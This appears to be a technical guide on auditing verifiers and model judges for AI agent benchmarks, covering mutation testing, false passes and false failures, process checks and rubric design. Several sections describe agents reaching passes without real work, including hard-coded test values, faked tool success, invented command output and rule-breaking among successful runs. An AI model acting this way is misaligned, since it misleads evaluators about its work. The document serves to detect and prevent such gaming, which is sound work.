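| The right orders and count, with one order listed twice | No | PASS |
| The right answer, with the complaint log rewritten in UTC | No | FAIL |
| A count of 12 with invented order numbers | No | FAIL |

The false pass comes from the repair. A Python set drops repeated items, so the verifier can't detect that an order appears twice. Sorting both lists before comparing them fixes this without again requiring a particular sequence.

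The builder should fill in the "Correct?" column from the task text before running the verifier, because it is easy to rationalize a label that matches a verdict you have already seen. If the label and the verdict disagree, the builder should use the task text to decide which is right. If the instruction had said only "list the orders", the attempt with a repeated order might be acceptable, and the builder would have to change either the label or the instruction. Yin and colleagues point out that the label and the verifier can share a mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they are correct.

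*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in professional engineering software, follows this order of work. Task authors labeled alternative and defective submissions from the requirements, and a second annotator reviewed the labels without relying on the verifier's output. The verifiers accepted five alternative designs and 80 solutions made with an alternative simulation program. They also accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions, though only after repairs. They rejected 21 empty deliveries and 21 reports with performance figures but no design files. Accepting the valid alternatives is good evidence that the verifiers don't require one particular solution. The defective submissions are crude, so rejecting them is only weak evidence that the verifiers would reject a nearly correct design.

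Builders can produce subtler errors automatically. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes verifiers, first auditing existing benchmarks to find official verdicts they could trust. Where the reference solution was a list of actions, they removed one step or changed one value slightly to get a near miss, and added a harmless look-up to get a valid alternative. On 33 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing, yet accepted at least one near miss. On those tasks it rejected only 53% of near misses on average. It rejected no valid alternatives.

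A test set should also include attempts that complete the task and then do something extra. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) repeated the last action of correct runs in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. In one task, the agent must ask coworkers for their share of a dinner bill, and the edited run asks one of them twice. The tests passed this run because they matched requests by recipient, which hides a duplicate just as the set does in the delivery-log verifier.

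Of 48 edited runs, 39 passed. A separate check of the database found that in 33 of those 39, the repeat had not registered as an extra change. The other six were confirmed false passes and came from two task templates. Adding one count check per template was enough to reject all six while still accepting the correct runs. The original verifiers had rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, so they would have scored perfectly on a test set made only of incomplete attempts.

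Abrich's other case, from WorkArena, is harder to spot. Agents fill in business forms, and a script on the page sets a flag if the agent changes a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which clears the flag. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field.

### Deleting a check to see who notices

A labelled test set can have gaps. Mutation testing finds them by introducing a small fault into the verifier and seeing whether any result changes. Suppose the builder deletes the line in the delivery-log verifier that compares the count with 12. All six attempts get the same verdicts, because the attempt with a count of 19 still fails on its order numbers. The test set never tests the count check by itself, and would miss a typing error that made the verifier accept any count of 12 or more. The builder should add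 an attempt with the right orders and a count of 13.

Deleting either of the other two checks changes a verdict. The attempt with invented order numbers passes without the order comparison, and the attempt that rewrote the complaint log passes without the checksum.

Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes to the verifiers of 222 tasks, and each task's test set detected every change to its verifier. Sometimes one check hid the loss of another. For 87 changes, they documented a comparison in which they disabled the interfering check in both versions of the verifier.

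Software engineers usually apply the method the other way round. They put small faults, called mutants, into a correct program and measure the share that the tests catch. For a benchmark, this turns one reference solution into many slightly wrong ones. Siddeeq and colleagues generated 4,008 mutants from their 185 reference solutions. The full test suites caught 82.6%, but the hidden tests, which alone decide the grade, caught only 74.8%. These figures are lower bounds, because some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them.

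In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) used mutants to audit RTLLM, a benchmark in which models write code for digital circuits. Of the 46 designs that could be audited, 72% had tests that caught fewer than 95% of the mutants, and three had tests that caught none. For two of those three, the missed faults included an inverted main output. Another reference design failed its own tests before Bhadra changed it.

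Bhadra's own suite had problems too. The first count put all 60 sets of tests above the 95% threshold, but corrections reduced this to 46. One cause was a faulty method for excluding mutants that supposedly behaved like the original. Excluding a mutant that the tests missed raises the score without improving the tests, so a builder should justify each exclusion. Seven of the ten sets that Bhadra had revised specifically to reach the threshold still fall short.

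### Verifier4Verifier and the Veritas gates

Two published procedures combine these steps. Yin and colleagues screen verifiers and their test sets with six checks, which they call Verifier4Verifier. Zhang and colleagues use five gates, numbered G1 to G5. The two overlap heavily:

| Step | Verifier4Verifier | Veritas | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the verifier on the reference solution | Replay | G1 | A broken environment, or a verifier that rejects its own reference |
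| Compare every verdict with its label and settle each mismatch | Replay | G4 | Wrong labels and verifier bugs |
| Repeat runs from the same starting state | Repeatability | G5 | Verdicts that change by chance |
| Tie each verdict to the exact attempt and verifier version | Provenance | – | Results left over from an older version |
| Look for attempts that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels | Input-label consistency | – | Distinctions that no verifier could make |
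| Try verifiers that always accept, always reject, or accept only the reference | Trivial baselines | G2, in part | Test sets that are too one-sided to expose a useless verifier |
| Delete or weaken one check | Mutation testing | G3 | Checks that no attempt tests |

G2 requires only that the verifier accept some attempts and reject others. Unlike the trivial baselines, it would not expose a verifier that accepts only the reference.

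A check for input-label consistency would flag the original delivery-log task, in which the agent submits only a number. The verifier receives the same input whether the agent guessed 12 or calculated it, but the two cases have opposite labels.

Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and excluded 45 because of confirmed defects in the source materials. Of these, 35 came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another Terminal-Bench task, the verifier checked for a browser alert and counted a browser that failed to start as having shown none. Three SWE-bench tasks had errors in how the verifier read its results, and one of these errors gave full credit when there were no test results to count. A single bug in shared code accounts for most of the exclusions, which is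 a good reason to test shared code first. It also means that 45 in 267 is not a useful estimate of how often verifiers fail.

Settling mismatches by hand, as G4 requires, prevents a different kind of error, which is mistaking a valid result for a false pass. Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of correct results from Terminal-Bench 4.0 by cutting the reference script short or corrupting an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of them. Of these, 34 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the cut had removed only a printed message. The other ten, from six tasks, were real false passes.

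### Passing without doing the work

Zhang and colleagues also audited Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in many industries, in which each task has its own verifier program. A language model read about 43,000 lines of verifier code for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected defects, of which 158 survived a second model's attempt to refute them. The researchers tested 70 of these by running concrete attempts, confirming 36 and refuting two. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment.

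The confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks. Including reported defects that nobody confirmed by running code would raise this to 62, so 27 is best read as a minimum. Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 describe a verifier that is too lenient and 29 describe one that is too strict. This split is less certain than the count of 27 because it includes untested reports, and because a model reading code may find a missing check more easily than an excessive one. Verifiers written by language models, by contrast, tend to be too strict.

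In the lenient cases, the output usually has the right form but the agent could have skipped the work:

- A data-processing task asks the agent to assign transactions to customers. The verifier compares five totals, so an agent that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.
- A survival-analysis task requires a script, which the verifier never runs. It searches the script for five text patterns, and one line of code that does nothing can contain them all. A solution with random survival times passes.
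- In a genetics task, the agent must pick out the genes whose activity differs. The verifier ignores wrongly chosen genes, so naming too many costs nothing.

Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* advises task authors to test outcomes and avoid brittle checks of source code. The survival-analysis verifier shows that such checks can also be too lenient. Outcome checks can be too shallow, though. In a task from a related science benchmark, the agent writes a program that locates damage in a metal plate, and the supplied placeholder always answers with the plate's centre. A model-written verifier that checked only for valid coordinates accepted the placeholder. A better one simulated damage at three known points and required the program to locate each within 3 cm, which the placeholder could not do.

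*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls such results "unearned passes", and its categories are useful for writing fabricated successes to include in a test set. They include hard-coding the values the tests expect, presenting a failed tool call as successful, and inventing the result of a command the agent never ran. A verifier that checks only the agent's final message can't easily detect the last two.

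Finding checks that are too strict requires different evidence, which a second verifier can provide. *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, checks the final database with hand-coded assertions and a separate verifier that looks at what changed. Its builders used disagreements between the two to find and correct assertions that were too strict.

### Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Once the builder has labels and verdicts, two measures summarise how well they agree. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates:

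balanced accuracy = (acceptance rate + rejection rate) / 2

A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, whatever the mix of attempts. Yin and colleagues use a score equal to twice this one, minus 100.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the verdict matches the label. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share that would match if the verifier assigned the same number of passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

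*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit in which verifiers judged 400 valid and 800 invalid outputs and made nine mistakes, an accuracy of 99.25%. But seven of those mistakes were among the 72 geometric outputs, where the verifiers rejected 6 of 24 valid outputs and accepted 1 of 48 invalid ones.

For the geometric outputs, the acceptance rate is 75% and the rejection rate 97.9%, so balanced accuracy is 86.5%. Verdict and label match on 65 of 72 outputs, which makes p_o 0.903. The verifiers passed 19 of the 72 and the labels pass 24, so

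p_e = (19/72 × 24/72) + (53/72 × 48/72) = 0.579

and κ = (0.903 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) = 0.77. With only 24 valid geometric outputs, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%.

Kappa also depends on the mix of valid and invalid outputs. If the same verifiers, with the same acceptance and rejection rates, judged a set in which only one output in 20 was valid, kappa would fall to 0.68 while balanced accuracy stayed at 86.5%. A builder who reports kappa should therefore also give both rates and state how verifier crashes are counted. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong, which is sensible because an agent whose attempt crashes the verifier gets no valid score.

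## Finding process checks that fail correct work

An agent can answer 12 without converting any times, by guessing or by copying the number from a file it wasn't supposed to see. It could also have overwritten the complaint log along the way. Builders add process checks to catch such behavior. But agents often do a job correctly in a way the builder never thought of, and a process check can then fail them.

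### How checks on the agent's steps go wrong

Suppose the delivery-log builder watches several good runs, notes what they have in common and turns each habit into a check. An agent could list the right 12 orders and still fail any of these:

| Process check | Correct attempt that fails it |
|---|---|
| The agent calls convert_timezone | It adds five hours in its own Python code |
| The agent opens the delivery log first | It opens the complaint log first |
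| The agent uses only tools on a permitted list | It lists the folder's contents with a harmless tool that the builder forgot |
| The agent saves the converted times to converted.csv | It keeps them in memory |
| The agent's calls match a recorded run exactly | It reads one of the files twice |

If the builder derived the process checks from the reference solution, the reference will pass them all, so the solvability checks won't reveal which ones fail correct work. To find those, the builder needs a valid alternative solution from the labelled test set.

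Such checks are easy to write without noticing the problem. Anthropic's guide illustrates the available options with a task to fix a login flaw, and one of the checks requires the agent to call read_file, edit_file and run_tests. An agent that made the same fix from the command line would fail. The guide adds that real coding evaluations typically rely on unit tests and a rubric for code quality, with other checks only as needed. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, where an unexpected path may be correct.

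### Deciding which process checks to keep

A builder should keep a process check only if the task states the requirement or every valid solution must include the step. Otherwise, the verifier should check the resulting state.

The delivery-log instruction never mentions convert_timezone, and an agent can convert the times without it, so the builder has to remove the check for its use. Adding "use convert_timezone" to the instruction would make the check fair, but it would also give away the insight the task is meant to test.

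Even when a process check tests for a step that every correct solution must take, it can fail correct work if it accepts only one way of doing that step. For example, every correct solution has to get the complaint times from the file, but a check that requires a call to read_file will fail an agent that opens the file in Python instead.

The list of order numbers still guards against guessing after the process check is removed. If the log contains 40 complaints, there are about 5.6 billion ways to pick 12 of them. Even an agent that had the 19 orders from the raw timestamps and knew to drop seven would guess the right ones only about once in 50,000 tries. But checking the list can't detect copying, because a copied list looks the same as one the agent worked out. The best protection against copying is to remove the exposed file, since an agent required to use a particular tool could call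 it and still copy the answer.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* similarly advises checking exactly what the task states. That advice can also justify a process check. If a task tells the agent to use a particular workbench in a program, a verifier that checks only the finished artifact would wrongly accept an equivalent artifact made in a different workbench.

### Verifiers written by 19 language models

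VerifierBench shows how often verifiers written by models fail correct work. Yin and colleagues gave each model the instruction and environment that an agent would receive, and asked it to write a verifier. The main weakness was a low rate of accepting correct work, which ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, compared with 79.2% to 96.3% for rejecting incorrect work. The acceptance rate also varied with the type of task.

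Acceptance rates averaged 79.2% on tasks that check tool calls, 40.2% on code changes and 27.7% on tasks that depend on interactions or the environment's final state. State-based tasks can therefore still produce false failures. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted 69% of reference solutions and 57% of attempts that used an alternative implementation or path.

Most false failures came from verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task. In stored records for nine of the models, these verifiers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of all false failures. They also inflate the rejection rates. A builder could catch all of them by running the reference solution once. Some may not contain an over-strict rule, since a verifier that returns "fail" because of an internal error counts the same way.

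Yin and colleagues read the code of selected verifiers to find out what went wrong in individual cases. In the banking task with the incomplete list of permitted tools, the agent has to submit a card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote the list to rule out unrelated changes but left out a query that looks up the customer's past disputes. Every correct attempt used that query, so the verifier rejected them all before running any of their actions.

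The model had tested its verifier on an attempt that should pass, but that attempt didn't use the query either. The test never succeeded anyway, because the model had used up its budget for running the environment. The model acknowledged in its final message that the testing was incomplete. Forbidding unrelated changes is reasonable, and a verifier can enforce it by comparing the database before and after the run, which leaves the agent free to look things up.

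In a Django task, another GPT-6 Astra verifier rejected any code change that touched a file named `__init__.py`. All four correct attempts edited such a file, which the task permitted. The model's own test passed because it edited a different file. A second verifier that the same model wrote for this task protected only the test files. It accepted all four correct attempts and rejected all ten wrong ones, so the ban on `__init__.py` was not needed to catch these wrong attempts.

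Other mistakes were in how the verifier interpreted the task. One verifier identified office items with a keyword list that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two of the three office items in an order. Another, written by Qwen3.7 Plus, treated an omitted argument as blank, although the tool's description gave a default value for it.

In the Django case, the model tested only solutions that its own rule already allowed, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing". They suggest tracing each condition back to the task and then testing an attempt that differs in a way the task permits, though they haven't measured how well this works. Their 16 examples of unjustified checks don't show how common each mistake is, because they chose the examples to explain known failures and all 16 came from GPT-6 Astra.

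### Outcome checks that are too narrow

A verifier that checks only the outcome can also fail correct work if it accepts just one version of that outcome. Anthropic mentions Terminal-Bench tasks that require a script but don't specify where to save it, even though the tests check only one location. By the rule for process checks, the builder should either specify the path or accept the script wherever the agent saves it.

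Sometimes the expected answer is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the correct state and gave the total as $708, the sum of the two remaining reservations. It failed because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling.

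Three experts reviewed agents' work on 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks, at an average of 10.8 minutes per task. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%):

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

On τ²-bench, eight of these were false failures and three were false passes. The paper doesn't give this split for the other three benchmarks. One of the false passes occurred because the expected database is unchanged, which also caused the do-nothing agent's passes in τ-bench. The customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning either.

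BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, compares the final state of a simulated environment with an expected state. Vaghasiya and colleagues closely examined 50 tasks and found that 20 of the 25 official failures were state mismatches. In some of these, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the final state differed in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request, or the run ended before the agent could make a correction. Comparing only the fields that the task should change would remove some of these false failures, but the verifier would then need a separate check for unwanted changes elsewhere.

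Vaghasiya and colleagues also built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks the final state first and uses a model judge only for qualities such as clear communication. The judge can't overrule a failed state check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and the other 19 were false failures. Tool-Veritas accepted 94.8% of correct work and rejected all incorrect work. These rates are much better than those of the model-written verifiers in VerifierBench, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

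An agent can also fail because the expected actions contradict the rules it was told to follow. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including nine with contradictions of this kind. When they excluded all 25, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the search for faults began with tasks that almost every agent had failed.

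In harder cases, people could reasonably disagree about the verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, its solution was better for the customer than the expected one. The verdict is a false failure if the task tests whether an agent can find the best option within the written policy, but it is defensible if the task tests whether the agent applies the policy as the airline intended. The builder needs a written claim about what the task tests to decide between them.

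### Twenty-eight verifier defects in ReviveBench

Numerical thresholds can also be too narrow. In ReviveBench, agents restore old scientific software or build engineering programs from written specifications, and hidden verifiers grade the results. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 defects that the researchers logged while building and auditing these verifiers. Twenty-four caused false failures and two caused false passes. The researchers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

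The imbalance may partly reflect how people find defects. When a strong model fails, people have a reason to check the verifier, whereas a false pass looks like a success and is easy to ignore. The 24-to-2 split is therefore good evidence that false failures are common, but weaker evidence that false passes are rare.

Some error tolerances were too tight for the prescribed method to meet. Running the reference implementation through the verifier didn't reveal this, because the reference answers and the grading formulas could share the same assumptions. The researchers therefore solved every case with the method the specification prescribes and recorded the error. On the first pass, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet, and they deleted one case.

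They also looked for agreement among failed programs. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. But agreement is only a reason to investigate. In a geometry case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The code that generated the reference had repaired a polygon whose edges crossed, while the grading code had not.

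One of the false passes shows why a builder might be tempted to check how a program works. A fluid-flow task was supposed to require a numerical solver, but a 134-line program without one got full marks after the researchers renamed one of its output fields. The program evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported its own error measure as zero. Liu and colleagues recommend recomputing any such measure from the submitted work. That would stop a program from making up its error figure, but it might not be enough here, because the formulas would still be in the specification. The task would also need cases whose answers the agent can't copy from the specification.

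### Loosening a check without letting bad work through

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, includes audits specifically for false failures. Its verifiers compare the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task, so an agent can do the work in any order. Two people complete each task independently, and then several strong agents attempt it. The agents sometimes find solutions that the task's author didn't anticipate.

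If correct work scores too low, for instance because of a harmless formatting difference, the fix depends on the range of valid outputs. If the range is limited, the builders loosen the check or use a tightly constrained model judge. Otherwise, they make the instruction more specific or remove the task.

A loosened check also needs testing on wrong attempts. In one of the benchmark's examples, the task is to find the shortest walking route. A verifier that checks only the places along the way would accept many valid ways of presenting the route, but it would also accept a driving route.

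### An audit of 150 failed computer-use runs

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* estimates how often false failures occur in five published benchmarks. The researchers sampled 150 runs that the benchmarks had scored as failures. Each run got one of four labels: a genuine failure, a false failure, a broken task (impossible, out of date or blocked by its environment), or unclear.

Two language models from different companies independently labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, also independently and without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. The final label for each of these runs was the one the people agreed on, or the majority vote if they disagreed. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given.

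| Benchmark | Failed runs | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) |

WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable replies, including a correct list of five book recommendations. OSWorld's state checks did not accept some valid alternatives, and one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench uses the live web, where search errors and CAPTCHAs blocked the agents. None of WorkArena's 24 failures looked wrongly graded, but with a sample that small, the true rate of false failures could still be up to about 14%.

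The overall rate of false failures has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7% to 16.6%, and disagreement between reviewers adds uncertainty. On the 104 runs that all reviewers labelled, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Both models found fewer false failures without screenshots, with one finding 8 instead of 14 and the other 6 instead of 10.

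The researchers sampled only failures, so the audit could not detect false passes. WorkArena looks reliable in the audit, but Abrich's experiment produced false passes on it.

The 10.7% is the share of failures that are false, not the share of correct work that the benchmarks reject. The share of correct work rejected also depends on how many attempts pass. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 attempts, every pass is correct, and 10.7% of the failures are false (every figure except the 10.7% is invented). If 400 attempts pass, about 64 failures are false, and the verifier accepts 86% of the correct work. If only 100 pass, about 96 failures are false, and the verifier accepts barely half of the correct work. With the same share of false failures, a verifier therefore rejects a much larger share of correct work on a hard benchmark.

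### Rules that the final state cannot show

Some requirements do apply to the agent's steps, such as an identity check before a refund. An agent that skips the check can leave the database in the same state as one that makes it, so the verifier has to inspect the trajectory.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) makes a strong case for this kind of checking. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent helps a patient get care by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. The simulator checks each action when the agent takes it. For example, the agent must have the patient's consent before it sends medical records to a clinic. The order is part of the requirement, because getting consent afterwards doesn't make the earlier disclosure acceptable.

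The verifier accepts any sequence of actions that breaks no rule, rather than requiring the agent to match a recorded one. It also accepts alternative end states where the builders have listed them. Before a case enters the benchmark, a program finds at least one permitted sequence that reaches all the required outcomes and replays it with only the tools and information that an agent has. This makes it much less likely that the rules make a task impossible.

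Across 14 models, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission, in 126 it acted or sent a message without the required evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited. Some runs had more than one fault. Counting rule violations also changes how the models compare. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in 52.5% of its runs.

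The running case file that agents see doesn't list the permission rules, although agents can open general guides to advocacy procedure. The check for patient consent is clearly worth keeping, because no acceptable solution can skip consent. A check for a rule that only an experienced advocate would know is harder to justify, unless the benchmark says that it tests professional knowledge. Vasudevan and colleagues report outcomes and rule-following separately, so a reader who doubts a rule can still use the outcome score.

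Other studies find even more rule-breaking among successful runs, but their figures depend heavily on what they count. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" to mean that the agent reached the correct final state by violating procedure. It classifies about 27% of GPT-5's successes and 78% of a Mistral model's successes on airline tasks as corrupt. A run counts as corrupt if it falls short on any of six measures, two of which concern interaction quality, such as whether the agent answered the user's questions.

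*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect τ²-bench scores and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). The most common was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. The system's protocol forbids this, so a benchmark builder can reasonably check for it, but it often doesn't affect the customer. A single pass-or-fail score that treats it like an unauthorised refund would be little help in judging whether an agent is safe to use. It would be better to report minor breaches separately and fail a run only for breaking rules that matter to the claim being tested.

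The same study also flags agents that reached the right final state without using a mandatory tool. These agents resemble the delivery-log agent that converted times in Python, except that their instructions required the tool.

Even a verifier that records every action can't check some rules with code alone. BABA-Bench's cases include another 134 conduct rules that require judging what the agent wrote. Vasudevan and colleagues left these out of the grade to avoid relying on a model judge, so an agent can break any of them and still pass.

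## Checking that a model judge and its rubric grade the right thing

Code can check a number or a database record but not whether an explanation makes sense, so a benchmark builder may use a model judge for that. The builder then has to check the rubric, the judge and the evidence the judge receives, because a problem with any of them can produce the same wrong verdict.

### Three sources of a wrong verdict

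Suppose the delivery-log task now asks the agent to write a short report that tells the operations manager how many complaints came before the parcel arrived and explains how the agent counted them. A model judge grades the report.

The rubric might omit the insight, like the one that required only "awareness of time zones". It might also describe the insight wrongly. A rubric that puts New York five hours ahead would fail reports that state the time difference correctly.

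A judge can also misapply a sound rubric. For example, the rubric may require a count of 12, but the judge passes a report of 19 because the explanation sounds careful. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a real case. A coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. Asked whether the assistant had kept its instructions private, the judge answered yes because the assistant had not revealed the key, even though it had mentioned the rule.

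Third, the judge may not be able to see the evidence. If a criterion requires the agent to leave the input files unchanged and the judge receives only the report, it has to guess or trust what the agent says. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by listing what the verifier will receive before anyone writes the checks. If nothing on the list can show whether the agent met a requirement, they mark the requirement as unchecked. When the agent's messages conflict with the final state, they go by the state.

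To find out whether a wrong verdict came from the rubric, the judge, or the evidence the judge was given, the builder can ask a person to apply the rubric literally, using only what the judge saw. If the person reaches the same wrong verdict, the rubric needs fixing. If the person reaches the right verdict, the judge is at fault. If the person can't decide, the evidence is probably missing, or the criterion is too vague to apply.

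### Rewriting a vague criterion

The builder should trace every criterion to the claim about what the task tests, and check that some criterion covers each part of the claim. The delivery-log claim requires the agent to convert the times and report 12. "Awareness of time zones" covers neither, and the claim explicitly rules out mentioning time zones without converting the times. Two criteria can replace it:

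> The report gives 12 as the number of early complaints. Accept any wording, such as "a dozen". Fail any other total, even if the report discusses time zones.

> The report explains that the two logs use different clocks and that the count allows for this.

The first criterion should be compulsory, because if it were one of ten equally weighted criteria, a report with the wrong count could still score 90%. The second is fair only because the instruction asks how the agent counted.

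The criteria are separate because an agent can satisfy one and not the other. When Peng and colleagues built a test set for judges, they dropped criteria that combined independent conditions, called for a subjective preference, depended on missing outside information, or could not be settled from the available evidence. One dropped criterion required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. About 6% of the criteria they started with were too ambiguous or unverifiable to keep, although people had written and checked them for published benchmarks.

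Judges may also grade more accurately when the rubric names something observable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five judges graded essays on several traits. All five were most accurate on cohesion, where the rubric names specific devices to look for, and least accurate on grammar, where the levels differ only in words like "many", "some" and "minimal". But grammar may be harder to grade anyway, so this result is only suggestive.

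### Testing the judge on reports with known verdicts

The labelled test set for a judge works like the one for a program, but it needs attempts aimed at the ways a reader can go wrong. For the count criterion, it might contain these:

| Test report | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Converts the times and gives 12 | Pass | The judge rejects good work |
| The same report, with raw timestamps and 19 | Fail | The judge isn't responding to the insight |
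| "A dozen customers complained too early" | Pass | The judge wants particular wording |
| A polished account of the two clocks, ending in 19 | Fail | The judge rewards fluent writing |
| The first report again, ten times | Pass every time | The verdict depends partly on chance |

The first two reports form a pair and should match in length, tone and layout, so that only the insight and its consequences differ. The builder should count a pair as correct only if the judge grades both reports correctly. A judge that passes everything would be right on half of the reports but on none of the pairs.

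In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on only the text of the criteria, and it predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance. This was suspicious, but it might only mean that some criteria are harder to meet than others. So they kept each medical question and criterion fixed and gave the judge a pair of answers, one written to satisfy the criterion and one written to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in the expected direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

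They also tried the reverse, keeping the answer and inverting the criterion. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. These figures are weak evidence about current judges because the judge was a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, so some pairs may not have differed as intended. The method takes little effort, though, and also works for the delivery-log rubric. If the criterion becomes "gives a number other than 12", every verdict should flip.

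WebArena's judge shows why the test set needs fluent wrong answers. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The expected answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive takes 8. Those add up to 53, but Zhu and colleagues report that the judge accepted the reply. It has the right places and two plausible durations, but no total to compare with 63.

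The same judge can be too strict. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports cases where a WebArena task didn't specify an answer format, which led the judge to mark answers wrong over superficial formatting differences. Testing the judge only on wrong answers would miss this problem, so the test set should also include paraphrases of correct answers.

Grading the same response repeatedly shows how much the verdict depends on chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that nine of its twelve essay judges were reliable enough to need only one grading, yet their scores were biased in a direction that depended on the judge. Averaging more runs from such a judge reduces random variation but not the bias.

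### The judge behind MCP-Atlas

Zhang and colleagues ran several of these tests on the judge for MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark. All 500 tasks share one judge, which compares the agent's answer with a list of factual claims. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off.

| Input to the judge | Correct behaviour | Tasks with an error |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Accept every claim | 25 |
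| A correct paraphrase | Accept | 47 |
| A number that is 4% off | Accept | 100 |
| A number that is 6% off | Reject | 40 |
| The same input, graded twice | Give the same verdict | 72 |

The 72 verdicts changed even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model's output least random, so a builder can't assume that temperature zero makes a judge's verdicts repeatable.

The judge's grades varied between repeats, and the judge did not fully accept the reference's own wording on 25 tasks. So some of the 47 rejections would probably have happened without any paraphrasing. Grading each version several times would separate the effect of the wording from the noise.

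The tolerance errors are easier to fix. A program could check whether one number is within 5% of another and get it right every time. Because all the tasks share the judge, this one fix would improve grading across the whole benchmark.

### Giving the judge access to the environment

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on what a judge needs to see. It uses one agent attempt at each of 24 investment-banking tasks, in which agents produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. The rubrics contain 2,464 criteria in total. Two practising bankers independently marked each criterion as met or unmet and agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels.

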